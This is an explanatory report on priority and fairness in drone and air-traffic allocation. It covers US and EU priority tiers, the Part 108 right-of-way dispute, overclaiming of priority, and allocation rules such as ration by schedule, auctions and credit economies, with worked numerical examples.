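In a flood, the usual priority order for flights may be wrong. A power-line inspection usually ranks below a medical delivery, but it may need to go first if a hospital is about to lose electricity. Software can list the waiting flights and show what each ranking would delay. Neither the software nor a company that runs traffic services for paying customers has the legitimate authority to decide whose need matters more.

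Emergencies call for rules written at short notice. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes choosing a new priority ranking, which then governs 600 flights. That is two seconds of human time per flight, all spent on the question that needs human judgement. Approving the flights one by one at 20 seconds each would take 200 minutes, and the decisions might be slightly inconsistent. The ranking should carry the official's name and expire after a fixed period unless someone renews it, or it could become the normal ranking by neglect. Rescue coordinators on the ground will know things the official does not, so they should be able to request exceptions for single flights.

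### Resolving a conflict seconds away

At Überlingen, the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction to climb or descend. A person who took 20 seconds to give approval would have used more than half that time before either aircraft began to manoeuvre. A veto is no safer, because a late one can turn one aircraft back into the other's path, and switching the system off mid-manoeuvre could do the same.

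People have to exercise authority over these decisions before and after the system makes them. Engineers and regulators write the logic, test it and state the exceptions in advance. Afterwards, investigators examine what the logic did, and regulators can change it or ground the equipment. A pilot on board can still refuse an instruction that would fly the aircraft into a mountain. A delivery drone has nobody on board to do that, so its designers have to anticipate more of the exceptions.

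## How emergency, public and commercial flights are ranked

Officials who write an allocator's rules must decide which flights go first when several request the same airspace. They usually set priority tiers, and the allocator serves every flight in a higher tier before any flight in a lower one. In aviation, "priority" also refers to three other advantages a flight can have, and software that confuses these meanings can hold back a flight its designers wanted to help.

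### Priority, right of way, exemption and reserved airspace

*Priority* determines the order in which a controller or allocator serves competing requests. An air ambulance with priority lands before an airliner that joined the queue earlier.

*Right of way* determines which of two aircraft must manoeuvre when their paths meet. US rules rank aircraft mainly by how easily they can get out of the way. RotatePilot's *14 CFR 91.113* gives the order as balloons, gliders, airships, aircraft towing something, and then ordinary aeroplanes and helicopters. A police helicopter on an urgent call must therefore give way to a balloon carrying tourists. According to CFI Notebook's *Right of Way*, an aircraft in distress has priority over all others, and when two aircraft of the same kind converge, the one on the other's right generally keeps its course.

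An *exemption* frees a pilot from a rule. In an emergency that needs immediate action, a US pilot may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, according to AVweb's *Say Again? #23*. A police crew with permission to fly lower than other aircraft also has an exemption, but it may still have to wait its turn for a landing pad.

*Reserved airspace* is a block that other flights must stay out of for a stated time. In UTM, an authorised body publishes the block as a "constraint", which can shut out urgent flights too unless someone writes in an exception. *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), from the nonprofit research organization CNA, describes an example from an FAA-funded trial near Fairbanks, Alaska, in July 2025. A practice mission to fly a defibrillator to a hiker had the highest of four priority levels, but in one run the software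 delayed the flight because it treated every reservation as a flight of infinite priority.

### The American controllers' list

US controllers work from FAA order JO 7110.65, whose latest change took effect on 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). In PointSixtyFive's *Chapter 2. General Control*, an unofficial copy that may lag behind the current edition, the paragraph on priority (2-1-4) makes first come, first served the default "as circumstances permit" and lists 16 exceptions.

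| Flight | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Aircraft in distress | Gives it right of way over all other traffic |
| Air ambulance | Gives priority when the pilot claims it by radio |
| President, vice president and their entourage | Gives priority when traffic and communications permit |
| Search and rescue; interceptors on active air defence missions | Gives priority and maximum assistance |
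| Six groups of government and military missions, most with code names such as FLYNET and SAMP | Gives priority, in some cases only on request or after separate authorisation |
| Flight Check aircraft, which test navigation equipment | Gives priority as required |
| Diverted flights; flights marked FALLEN HERO | Gives priority if able |
| Instrument flights competing with visual flights on a special clearance | Puts the instrument flight first |
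| Flights in the North American Route Program | Does not apply the usual route restrictions |

The last entry is an exemption, so even the controllers' own list mixes the categories. The order also gives little guidance on how the exceptions rank against one another. Aircraft in distress come first, but a controller has to use "good judgment" when an air ambulance and a search aircraft ask for the same runway. Keeping aircraft apart takes precedence over all of this. The default is flexible too, and FLYING's *First Come, First Served* lists aircraft speed, route and weather among the reasons controllers depart from it.

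An experienced controller can work with a list like that, but an allocator needs a rule for every pair of claims. International guidance fills in part of the order. IFATCA's *Harmonisation Medical Flight Statuses in Air Traffic Management* reports that ICAO's procedures place hospital aircraft and aircraft carrying urgent patients ahead of search and rescue, but that states apply medical status inconsistently.

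Timing is a further difficulty for planning software. An air ambulance pilot gets priority by saying "MEDEVAC" on the radio. FAA's *Operational Priority for MEDEVAC Flights* (2020) clarifies that the same word in the flight plan is informational only and gives no priority. But a tool such as SMART rearranges flights hours before the pilot makes that call. If it ignores the label in the flight plan, it may delay an ambulance that would have had priority in the air. If it follows the label, it gives priority based on a flight plan entry, which the controllers' order does not do.

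None of this ranks delivery drones against each other, because controllers don't normally provide services to drones flying at or below 400 feet.

### Europe's two tiers for drones

Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), the U-space law, requires traffic service providers to give priority to drones on "special operations". They handle requests of the same priority in the order they arrive.

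The regulation takes its definition of special operations from Article 4 of the older Regulation 923/2012, which contains Europe's common rules of the air. That article lets authorities exempt certain public-interest flights from particular rules. It covers police and customs work, traffic surveillance, medical flights, search and rescue, and firefighting, among others. Lawmakers have reused this list of possible exemptions as a priority tier, so a drone carrying a defibrillator has the same rank as one watching motorway traffic, and the traffic drone goes first if it applied first.

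Two urgent flights of equal rank could realistically conflict. DroneLife (2026) describes tests in which two high-priority public safety agencies tried to use the same airspace at once. ANRA Technologies was the traffic service provider, and researchers studied how digital tools could help resolve such conflicts quickly.

Article 10 is also unclear about flights already authorised. The priority rule applies when providers process requests. A separate paragraph requires them to change or withdraw existing authorisations because of new airspace restrictions or crewed traffic, especially a crewed aircraft in an emergency, but it doesn't mention drones on special operations. Providers may alter an authorisation during any phase of a flight, so they probably have the power to move a parcel drone for an ambulance service's drone. The text is less clear about whether they must.

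### When a higher tier arrives after acceptance

The American drone industry uses a standard that leaves the ranking of flights to governments. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), the F3548-21 standard used in the Dallas system, assumes that a regulator has decided which operations belong in which tier and whether flights in the same tier may overlap. A lower-tier flight must plan around a higher-tier one. If flights in the same tier may not overlap, airspace is allocated first come, first served.

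In the United States, providers follow a common rulebook from the industry-led Shared Airspace programme, which Unmanned Airspace describes as an effort to share airspace management data. The version of the rulebook that providers had to support by 6 March 2026 has only two priority levels, low and high, according to *SDD v2.0 PRD*, Lamprecht's draft specification for the drone company DroneUp. High-priority flights may overlap low-priority ones, including those already in the air.

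Suppose a provider has accepted a parcel flight for take-off at 14:10. At 14:05 an ambulance service files a plan for a high-priority flight through one of the same blocks of airspace. The ambulance service's provider can accept that plan despite the overlap, and both providers have to notify their users. The parcel flight remains accepted, but its provider may not activate it while the overlap remains, so the operator has to delay it or choose another route.

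If the parcel drone had taken off at 14:04, its plan would already be active, and the requirements would not cancel it. Its operator would receive a warning and decide what to do. Any change to the plan must not create a new conflict with a high-priority flight, although an existing conflict may remain. The two drones' plans may therefore cover the same airspace at the same time for a while. ASTM estimates that keeping plans apart makes a mid-air collision 100 to 1,000 times less likely, given its assumptions about how many drones take part and how often they stray. When an urgent flight overlaps an active one, the pair loses that protection and depends on the operators and any collision avoidance equipment to keep them apart.

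CNA's trial used a more cautious rule, under which even an emergency flight could not overlap one already in the air. That protects the parcel drone but might delay the patient. The better choice depends on how quickly an airborne drone can respond. Pilots in the trial at first took more than two minutes on average to acknowledge a change of plan, and less than a minute by the end. The slowest acknowledgement in most runs took between 3 and 17 minutes, often because the pilot was busy flying. A fleet whose software reroutes its drones automatically could respond much faster, so allowing overlap makes more sense there.

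The ASTM standard sets no requirements for fairness. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, pre-emption (a higher-tier flight displacing a lower one), negotiation and fairness among the topics for the next version.

### Should a silent aircraft give way to a drone?

The most heated American dispute is over right of way. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, which covers drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, would give drones *presumptive right of way* over some crewed aircraft. Those aircraft would have to give way unless an exception applied.

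PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight* (2026) lists the exceptions. The drone must yield if the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position with ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device. It must also yield in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), over the most densely populated areas, and to aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.

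The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments. On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for another 14 days, but only on right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible. Wieczorek (2026), in *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*, sees that narrow scope as a sign that these two issues are the main points of dispute.

The case for the drones is largely about cost. A drone that must yield to everyone needs sensors to detect aircraft that transmit nothing. The FAA would require these sensors only over the densest areas and in Class B and C airspace, but commenters said that even this could be prohibitively expensive. A small transmitter on each crewed aircraft would make detection much easier. Reliable Robotics, which is developing remotely piloted Cessna Caravans, wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B Out and suggests rebates to encourage this, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS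 Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*. The company would benefit, since its large aircraft would broadcast and so gain right of way over small drones.

Balloonists replied that a balloon can't dodge a drone, and that the cheap alternative transmitter the FAA envisages does not exist yet. Several pilots' and operators' groups, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, asked that crewed aircraft have right of way everywhere and that drones be responsible for detecting and avoiding them. Vertical Aviation International, which represents the helicopter industry, argued that the rules should keep protecting the least manoeuvrable aircraft and those with people on board.

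The pilots have the stronger argument about what happens in the air. Under the proposal, drones would not broadcast ADS-B Out either, because the FAA fears overloading the frequencies. A pilot without a transmitter would have to see a small drone in time to avoid it. If a helicopter at 100 knots meets a drone head-on at 100 kilometres an hour, they close at about 80 metres a second, so a pilot who spots the drone at 500 metres has about six seconds to react. The exceptions also don't cover a medical helicopter landing on a road, because it is not at an airport or heliport. If its transmitter had failed, it might have to give way to a delivery drone.

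The drone operators are right, though, that owners have little reason to buy a transmitter if aircraft without one always have right of way. Requiring crewed aircraft to carry one would address that directly. The FAA considered an ADS-B Out mandate below 500 feet and left it out because of the burden, but in January it asked for views on some kind of equipment requirement. The final text is not yet public, so nobody outside government can say which approach it takes.

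### Danger, public function and the cost of delay

A regulator filling in the tiers needs a reason for putting one flight above another. Most of the entries on the controllers' list rest on danger to life or on a public function, and some, such as diverted flights, owe more to the cost of delay. (FALLEN HERO flights carry the remains of service members, and their priority is a matter of respect.)

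*Danger to life* is the most widely supported criterion, but it should be defined as the danger that waiting would add. A passenger jet normally has far more lives at stake than a defibrillator drone, yet a minute's delay harms none of its passengers.

A flight has a *public function* if it carries out a government task, such as policing, defence or firefighting. Supporters of ranking flights this way can point out that elected governments assign these tasks and answer for them. US law gives public function considerable weight. A federal plan for running the air traffic system with too few controllers, reprinted by CustomsMobile, allows priority for presidential flights and flights carrying critical government employees, as well as military and medical flights.

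*Cost of delay* ranks flights by what their users lose while waiting, but it must also account for how long each flight will occupy the airspace. Suppose a survey drone loses $2 for every minute it waits and needs a block of airspace for 20 minutes, while a parcel drone loses $0.50 a minute and needs the same block for one minute. Sending the survey drone first costs the parcel company $10, while sending the parcel drone first costs the survey company $2. To keep the total loss down, an allocator should divide each flight's cost per minute of delay by the minutes of airspace it needs, then serve the flight with the highest result first. The parcel drone goes first in this example because its result is 0.50 and the survey drone's is 0.10. The method depends on companies reporting their costs honestly, and it belongs within a commercial tier, as one of several ways to share capacity among flights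 of equal rank.

Suppose a defibrillator drone and an air taxi short of battery need the same landing pad, and both flights involve danger to life. The air taxi, carrying a pilot and three passengers, is two minutes away and has nine minutes of usable battery. The drone needs the pad for one minute. The drone should go first, because the taxi would still land with six minutes of battery left. If the taxi had only three minutes of battery, it should go first, because waiting for the drone would leave it with none on landing.

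The labels "medical" and "passenger" would not have shown this difference. US controllers' rules handle it fairly well for ordinary aircraft. A pilot who reports "minimum fuel" is warning that any undue delay could cause an emergency, but gets no priority. To get priority, the pilot must declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes. Once the taxi's pilot does that, the taxi outranks the drone under both American and European rules. Putting declared distress first may occasionally pick the wrong flight. If a minute's delay raised the patient's chance of dying by five percentage points and each of the four taxi occupants' by one point, the expected losses would be 0.05 and 0.04 lives, and an allocator that compared them would send the drone first. But nobody will know those numbers at the time, so the plain rule is more dependable.

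If police are using a surveillance drone to search for an armed suspect near a school, the danger to life justifies making parcel drones give way. If they are using it to watch routine traffic, the only argument for priority is that policing is a public function. Article 10 treats both police flights the same because the regulation classifies flights by type of work, not urgency. CNA's four levels distinguish them better, ranking public safety work that needs a more immediate response above time-sensitive work that can wait a little.

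Surveillance flights also occupy airspace for a long time. At 13 deliveries an hour, roughly the rate at each shared site near Dallas, a police drone that closes the area for 40 minutes delays about nine deliveries. That may be justified when police are looking for a suspect, but it is hard to justify for a traffic count that could start an hour later. Ranking flights by mission instead of agency would let police drones go ahead of parcels when their mission is urgent, and let a private company's drone go ahead of the police when it is carrying a defibrillator.

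A courier flight carrying a kidney to a waiting patient should lose its priority when it reaches the hospital. The operator, aircraft and call sign stay the same on the return flight, but the aircraft is empty and a delay would waste only some of the company's crew time.

An empty aircraft can still be urgent. The flight to collect the kidney carried no cargo, but delaying it could have been as harmful as delaying the flight back to the patient. An allocator that ranked flights only by their cargo would get this wrong. It is better to rank each leg by what depends on its arrival time, which means the operator has to claim priority for each leg separately. Software can't check most of these claims when operators submit them.

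### How false claims spread

In CNA's simulations of 250 flights a day, ranking flights by priority cut cancellations among high-priority flights by 91% but raised cancellations overall by an average of 16%. The increase fell on deliveries, which made up 93% of the flights. In a looser exercise on the last day of the trial, the pilot playing the commercial operator had to replan so often that they merged several deliveries into one flight, which went outside the airspace in the filed plans. Operators in the trial declared their own priority, so one with low priority might also respond by claiming a higher tier.

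In a simple queueing model, flights request a single landing pad at random, 0.8 times a minute on average. Each flight occupies the pad for a time that varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, so the pad is busy 80% of the time. A top-tier flight goes to the front of the queue but can't interrupt a landing.

The total load is ρ, here 0.8, and the load from the top tier alone is ρ₁. Every arriving flight first waits for any landing in progress. The pad is busy 80% of the time, and with this distribution a landing in progress has a minute left on average, however long it has already taken. Averaged over all arriving flights, this wait, R, is therefore 0.8 minutes.

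A top-tier flight then waits only for top-tier flights ahead of it. If its average total wait is W₁, those flights account for ρ₁W₁ of it, so W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. Rearranged:

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

A lower-tier flight waits for everyone already in the queue, and also for top-tier flights that arrive later and overtake it. Its average wait is:

W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

Without tiers, flights wait R / (1 − ρ) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 minutes on average. If 10% of flights are in the top tier, ρ₁ is 0.08, so top-tier flights wait an average of W₁ = 0.8 / 0.92 = 0.87 minutes and the rest wait an average of W₂ = 0.87 / 0.2 = 4.35 minutes.

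| Share of flights in the top tier | Top-tier wait (minutes) | Lower-tier wait (minutes) | Gain from being in the top tier (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 4.35 | 3.48 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 90% | 2.86 | 14.29 | 11.43 |
| 100% | 4.00 | – | – |

The average delay across all flights is four minutes in every row, so priority only moves delay from one flight to another. This is worthwhile when 10% of flights have priority, because each urgent flight saves more than three minutes and each of the others waits 21 seconds longer.

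The last column shows why overclaiming encourages more overclaiming. When 10% of flights claim priority, an honest operator waits about three and a half minutes longer per landing than if it had overclaimed. When half of them claim it, the difference is more than five minutes, and the temptation to overclaim keeps growing. If every operator eventually overclaims, a genuine emergency that used to wait 52 seconds waits four minutes, the same as it would without tiers.

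Real operators book ahead and can sometimes use another pad, so the exact waits will differ. If the pad were busy only half the time, top-tier status would save a flight about half a minute if 10% of flights had it, and few companies would lie to gain that. A regulator can therefore concentrate its checks on crowded places and hours.

### Keeping claims honest

*Verified status* means that someone checks an operator's entitlement before the operator can use the top tier. In the American Shared Airspace scheme, operators must send a written justification to a committee before using high priority. In the UK, the CAA's *Flight priorities* links the regulator's response to the type of activity and the priority or status it may grant. These checks keep out pizza companies and cause little delay, because they happen before the emergency. They are less effective against an organ courier that has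 genuine status but uses it for a return flight that isn't urgent. They can also exclude someone with a real emergency and no paperwork, such as a surveyor whose drone is the nearest one able to carry a defibrillator.

Some responsibility can stay with the person who sends the flight. The United States has a list of eight flight priorities for security emergencies, set out in the eCFR. The accompanying rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the originator of each flight to verify that its mission fits the priority claimed. An allocator could similarly require a named person to vouch for each leg.

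*Later review* lets the flight go at once and checks its claim to priority afterwards, against a dispatch record or a hospital's request. This suits emergencies best, since nobody has to prove anything while a patient waits. But it needs records, and under the Shared Airspace rules, providers must delete data received from one another within 45 days unless an authority needs them for longer to analyse an incident, so a routine review has to start soon after the flight. The DroneUp draft notes that partners had asked to track the effect of high-priority flights, but that the monthly report had no updated template for this. Without those figures, a rise in the share of high-priority flights from 10% to 50% could go unnoticed until deliveries slowed.

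*Penalties* help reviews deter false claims. A company considering a false claim compares the value of the time it would save with the fine it risks. Suppose 10% of flights claim priority, a minute is worth $1 to a parcel company, and reviewers catch 2% of false claims. A false claim saves the company $3.48, so the fine must exceed $174 to make lying unprofitable. For an air taxi company that loses $50 a minute, the figure is about $8,700. A flat fine would therefore be too small to deter the air taxi company or far larger than needed to deter the parcel company. A worse problem is that large fines may discourage people from claiming priority when they need it. Regulators should reserve large fines for claims an operator knew to be false, and treat good-faith mistakes much as they would a false fire alarm.

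*Quotas* cap the number of top-tier flights an operator may make. They require no investigation and stop the share of priority flights from creeping up. But the number of emergencies varies from day to day. An ambulance service that averages eight real emergencies a day, arriving at random, will have more than ten on about 18% of days, and a flood or a train crash could bring dozens. On those days, a hard limit of ten would give some emergency flights the same priority as ordinary deliveries. It is safer to let the eleventh flight go and review its claim the next morning.

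## Dividing scarce airspace among commercial users

Priority tiers determine whether an ambulance service's drone goes ahead of a parcel drone, but not which of two parcel drones goes first. Most flights compete with others of the same rank, and the usual tie-break is first come, first served. The FAA uses a different rule for airlines in bad weather, and researchers have proposed optimisation, auctions and tradable credits.

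### Four measures of a fair division

The runway in the earlier example can take only 35 of the 42 arrivals that airlines want in one hour, so seven flights have to move to the next hour. Suppose a large airline has 24 of the 42 arrivals, a medium-sized one has 12 and a small regional one has 6. Moving a flight costs them $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 respectively, because their aircraft carry different numbers of passengers.

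In the formulas below, eᵢ is the number of flights that airline i has scheduled, xᵢ is the number it must move, cᵢ is its cost of moving one, and n is the number of airlines.

| Aim | Formula | Flights moved (large, medium, small) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: least total cost | Minimise Σcᵢxᵢ | 0, 1, 6 | $8,000 |
| Equal treatment: the same burden for each airline | Bring (Σxᵢ)² / (nΣxᵢ²) as close to 1 as possible | 2, 2, 3 | $13,000 |
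| Proportional shares: the same fraction of each schedule | xᵢ = 7eᵢ / 42 | 4, 2, 1 | $17,000 |
| Protection of the worst-off: the smallest possible maximum loss | Minimise the largest cᵢxᵢ | 1, 2, 4 | $11,000 |

The efficient plan is the cheapest, but it removes all the regional airline's flights from the hour. The formula for equal treatment is the Jain index, which Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) use in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* to compare the gains of bidders for airport slots. The index is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 1/n when one of n parties has everything. It measures only evenness, so three airlines that each move ten flights get the same score as three that each move one.

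The unit used to measure loss matters as much as the formula. If the regulator measures loss in dollars, a rule that protects the worst-off airline still moves four of the regional carrier's six flights. The same rule gives the same answer as proportional shares when loss is measured as a share of each airline's schedule.

Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies. All wanted drone traffic rules to be fair, but they had no agreed definition of fairness. The paper adds *envy-freeness* as a possible definition, meaning that no operator would prefer another's outcome to its own, and leaves the choice of definition to the regulator. *FairFly* (2020), a design for planning drone routes, offers three definitions of fairness, one of which favours privileged operators. It warns that smaller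 operators may stay out of the market without an explicit and transparent rule.

### Why filing order rewards early requests

First come, first served is appealing because everyone has the same chance to be first. The rule came to drones from crewed aviation, where an aircraft has to fly to a place to be first there. Drone traffic services compare plans before take-off, so an operator can be first by filing a request, which costs almost nothing. A specialist at Airbus's drone traffic unit called this "first-requested, first-served" in Aviation Today's *ATM Modernization* (2023).

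Seuken and colleagues point out that if reservations are free and cancellable, a self-interested operator in congested airspace should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that it will need a slot next Tuesday, and the slot would be worth $10 to it if it did. A free reservation has an expected value of $2, so the company makes one. A competitor that would certainly use the slot, and values it at $7, then finds it taken. If the first company cancels at the last minute, the slot may go unused.

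A cancellation charge would help. The speculator would pay it 80% of the time, so any charge above $2.50 would make this reservation unprofitable. With a $2.50 charge, an operator that is 90% sure of flying would pay 25 cents on average. Charging for the reservation itself has a similar effect. *Stochastic Corridor Time Network Capacity Planning for Low Altitude Airspace Systems* (2026) models a drone delivery company that buys time in air corridors before it knows its customers' orders, and weighs expected revenue against the cost of the reservations. The model has only one buyer, so it can't show how rivals would divide a corridor.

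Seuken and colleagues think it would be a mistake for regulators to watch for abuse and correct the rules later, because manipulation can make the data look healthy. In cities where parents choose schools, many learn to rank first a school that is likely to accept their child, so most families are recorded as getting their first choice. Drone operators could likewise learn to file only the plans they expect to get. Regulators could then learn little from a 98% acceptance rate about how many flights operators had given up on.

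Even without any manipulation, the rule favours people who can plan ahead. A surveyor who could work at any time of day may book noon a week in advance and block the delivery of a hot meal ordered at 11:40. *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM* (Evans, Egorov and Munn, 2020) tested the rule by simulating two drone operators with overlapping service areas. According to CNA's summary, delays became significantly unbalanced between the two when operators filed closer to take-off and when traffic grew. *Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations* (Sachs, Evans and colleagues, 2020) argues that fairness is a concern even at low traffic volumes and that incentives for fair behaviour need to come early. Introducing them early is sensible because companies that have built a business on early filing will resist a later change.

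Operators of charter and business jets have a related worry about access under SMART. At their convention in October 2026, a senior official of the National Business Aviation Association asked FAA administrator Bryan Bedford whether the system would accommodate on-demand flights or mainly benefit scheduled airlines. Bedford called it "a huge improvement" because these operators currently have "zero visibility" into access to the airspace (Ryan, 2026, *SMART Could Improve Business Aviation Access, Bedford Says*). That doesn't answer the question, because a charter operator who can see that every slot is full still can't fly.

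One remedy is to hold some capacity back for late requests. If a drone corridor can take 20 flights an hour, the allocator could open 15 of those places a week ahead and hold the other five until half an hour before departure. Some of those five will go unused on quiet days, but few requests will have been turned away to keep them free.

### Ration by schedule

When storms cut the number of arrivals an airport can accept, the FAA holds flights on the ground at their departure airports. It assigns the remaining arrival slots in the order of the published timetable, a method called *ration by schedule*. Airlines published that timetable long before the storm, so filing early on the day gives them no advantage.

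A second step, *compression*, fills the gaps that cancellations leave. Suppose airline A holds a 10:00 slot, B has 10:04, C has 10:08, and A has another flight at 10:12. A cancels its first flight, and its second can't arrive before 10:07. Compression moves B to 10:00, C to 10:04 and A's second flight to 10:08. Every remaining flight arrives four minutes earlier, and A has a reason to announce the cancellation promptly instead of keeping a slot it won't use.

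Assigning landing slots in timetable order is clever, but it ignores how much harm each delay does. A half-empty regional jet may land ahead of a large aircraft whose passengers are about to miss their connections. Each airline can rearrange flights among its own slots, which helps large airlines more than an airline with one arrival. A charter flight arranged at short notice has no place in the timetable, so the FAA must fit it in by some other rule.

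The timetable also reflects advantages that established airlines already hold. At the most crowded airports, airlines need a slot to schedule a flight, and "grandfather rights" let them keep it indefinitely as long as they use it enough. Pham and colleagues say this makes entry hard for new airlines and encourages incumbents to hoard slots. A rule that follows the timetable during a storm preserves the incumbents' advantage.

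### Optimisation with a fairness limit

A regulator can have an optimisation program find the cheapest plan within a limit, such as the maximum share of its flights that any airline may lose. In the runway example, the cheapest plan without a limit costs $8,000 and moves all six regional flights. If no airline may lose more than half of its flights, the cheapest plan costs $11,000 and moves four flights from the medium airline, three from the regional one and none from the large one. Lowering the limit to a third raises the cost to $13,000, and lowering it to a sixth raises the cost to $17,000.

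The operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas and his co-authors use the term *price of fairness* for the efficiency lost to a fairness rule. In this example, giving up the first $3,000 saves three regional flights, while giving up the last $4,000 saves one more, so a regulator might reasonably stop at a half or a third. Other limits restrict *reversals*, in which a flight lands ahead of one scheduled before it.

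Flight requests keep arriving after a program has made its first plan. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Air Traffic Flow Management*, Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) applied optimisation to drone traffic and had the program replan repeatedly as demand changed. Efficiency fell, and the effect on fairness varied with the measure they used. An operator and a regulator using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same traffic had become less fair.

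Optimisation has another weakness here. The program needs to know what a delay costs each company, and each company has a reason to exaggerate.

### Two slots and three applicants

Auctions are meant to solve that problem. Suppose operators A, B and C file, in that order, for two slots in the same airspace. A slot is worth $4 to A, $10 to B and $7 to C. Filing order gives the slots to A and B, for a total value of $14. Giving them to B and C would yield $17, the most possible.

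In a *Vickrey auction*, operators submit sealed bids and the highest bids win. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the other bidders get. If A, B and C bid $4, $10 and $7 for one slot each and two slots are available, B and C win. Without B, A and C would get $11 between them. With B, they get only C's $7, so B pays the $4 difference. C also pays $4, because A and B would get $14 without C but get $10 with it.

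A winner's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidders have no reason to lie about what a slot is worth to them. If C bid $5, it would still win and still pay $4. If C bid $3, it would lose a slot worth $7 to it that it could have had for $4. If A bid $8 to win, it would pay $7 for a slot worth $4 to it.

If an emergency flight, which outranks all three, takes one of the two slots, B wins the other and pays $7, the amount C would have gained from it. Filing order would have given that slot to A. Halving capacity raises the loss from using filing order from $3 to $6, so the choice of rule matters more when airspace is scarcer.

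The auction produces more value, but the operators don't receive all of it. Under filing order, A gains $4 and B gains $10. Under the auction, B keeps $6 after paying, C keeps $3, A gets nothing, and $8 goes to whoever runs the auction. The three operators together keep $9 instead of $14, which helps explain why an industry might oppose an auction that uses the airspace better.

Resale can reach the same result. If A gets a slot by filing first and sells it to C for $5.50, the total is again $17 and nobody is worse off than under filing order. However, resale would make speculative filing much more attractive, because a company with no drones could file first and sell the slot.

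### Auctions for landing pads and airport slots

*Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) extends the Vickrey method to vertiports, the landing sites for air taxis. Each operator submits a menu of routes and times for each aircraft, with a bid for each option. A service provider picks the combination with the highest total of weighted bids, minus a penalty for congestion, within each site's limits on arrivals, departures and parked aircraft. This is harder than an ordinary slot auction because, when a site is full, an aircraft may be able to land only if another leaves at the same moment.

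An operator with weight ρᵢ then pays

pᵢ = (best result for the others without its bids − their result with its bids) / ρᵢ

where each result includes the congestion cost. Su and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is always an operator's best choice under this rule, and that a truthful bidder never pays more than its flights are worth to it. They report no simulation results.

The weights are meant to stop large operators from monopolising the sites. In the paper's example, each operator's weight is the logarithm of its number of aircraft, but this would favour large operators. The weight multiplies every bid, so a dollar from a company with 100 aircraft would count twice as much as a dollar from a company with 10, and a company with one aircraft would have a weight of zero. A weight that falls as the fleet grows would suit the purpose better.

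Airlines often want combinations of slots, since a landing slot is of little use without a later take-off slot. An auction can let them bid on bundles, but the number of possible bundles grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten slots to more than four million for 22. Pham and colleagues train neural networks to design these auctions and let a regulator adjust the balance between revenue, total value and fairness. In a case study based on slots at Reagan National Airport, their learned auctions raised up to 180% more expected revenue than the Vickrey-type auction, and one variant averaged $536,300, or 284% more.

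Higher revenue is a doubtful goal for public airspace, because a seller can raise it by withholding slots to increase competition, which leaves usable capacity empty. The learned auctions are also only approximately truthful. The networks produce fractional shares, and Pham and colleagues did not establish how truthful the auctions remain once their method turns those shares into whole slots. An airline with good analysts would look for ways to gain by misreporting what slots are worth to it.

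### Credits instead of cash

Credits let operators express urgency without spending money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) defines a *karma economy* as one in which users bid tokens for a resource that is allocated repeatedly. Users can't bid more than they hold. The highest bidders win, and an operator that gives way can bid more later. The system redistributes the tokens it collects, so the average balance stays constant.

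*Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies credits to airlines that already hold slots. When capacity falls from C to C′, each airline's entitlement shrinks in proportion, from e to eC′/C. An airline that ends up with x slots then pays (x − eC′/C)p credits, where p is the price per slot. If capacity drops from 52 arrivals an hour to 39, an airline with 12 slots is entitled to nine. If it uses only seven and the price is five credits, it earns ten credits to use later in the day.

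The simulation covered one day at San Francisco, with 591 arrivals by 52 airlines, and compared credits with ration by schedule plus compression. In the mild case, capacity fell to 39 arrivals an hour for four hours. In the severe case, the airport took no arrivals for two hours and then 26 an hour for five hours. The simulation also tested four ways of handing out the initial credits.

| Rule | Total cost, mild | Total cost, severe | Flights cancelled, severe |
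|---|---|---|---|
| Ration by schedule plus compression | $72,200 | $6.08 million | 30 |
| Credits: equal for each airline | $42,500 | $5.00 million | 51 |
| Credits: by cost of delaying the airline's flights | $25,900 | $5.40 million | 34 |
| Credits: by seats | $29,800 | $5.35 million | 31 |
| Credits: by flights | $27,100 | $5.65 million | 33 |

Credits cut the total cost in every run, but the largest saving in the severe case came with 21 extra cancellations. The model counts only a $305 refund per passenger as the cost of a cancellation. If each extra cancellation cost about $51,000 more in rebooking, stranded crews and lost goodwill, that saving would disappear. The baseline also assigns slots without regard to cost. If it leaves out the swaps that airlines already make among their own flights, the study overstates the benefit of credits.

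Kim and colleagues also prove that a credit market cannot in general have four properties at once: full efficiency, truthful bidding, no loss for participants, and no dilution of the credits held by non-participants. Their design guarantees the last two and approximates the first two.

The hardest problem with credits is deciding how many each operator gets. A delivery company may need thousands of flights a day, and a wedding photographer one a month. Seuken and colleagues note that credits based on stated need would encourage operators to exaggerate, while credits based on past flights would encourage pointless flying and leave the photographer with almost none. Letting operators buy more credits would solve this, but only by making the scheme a money market again.

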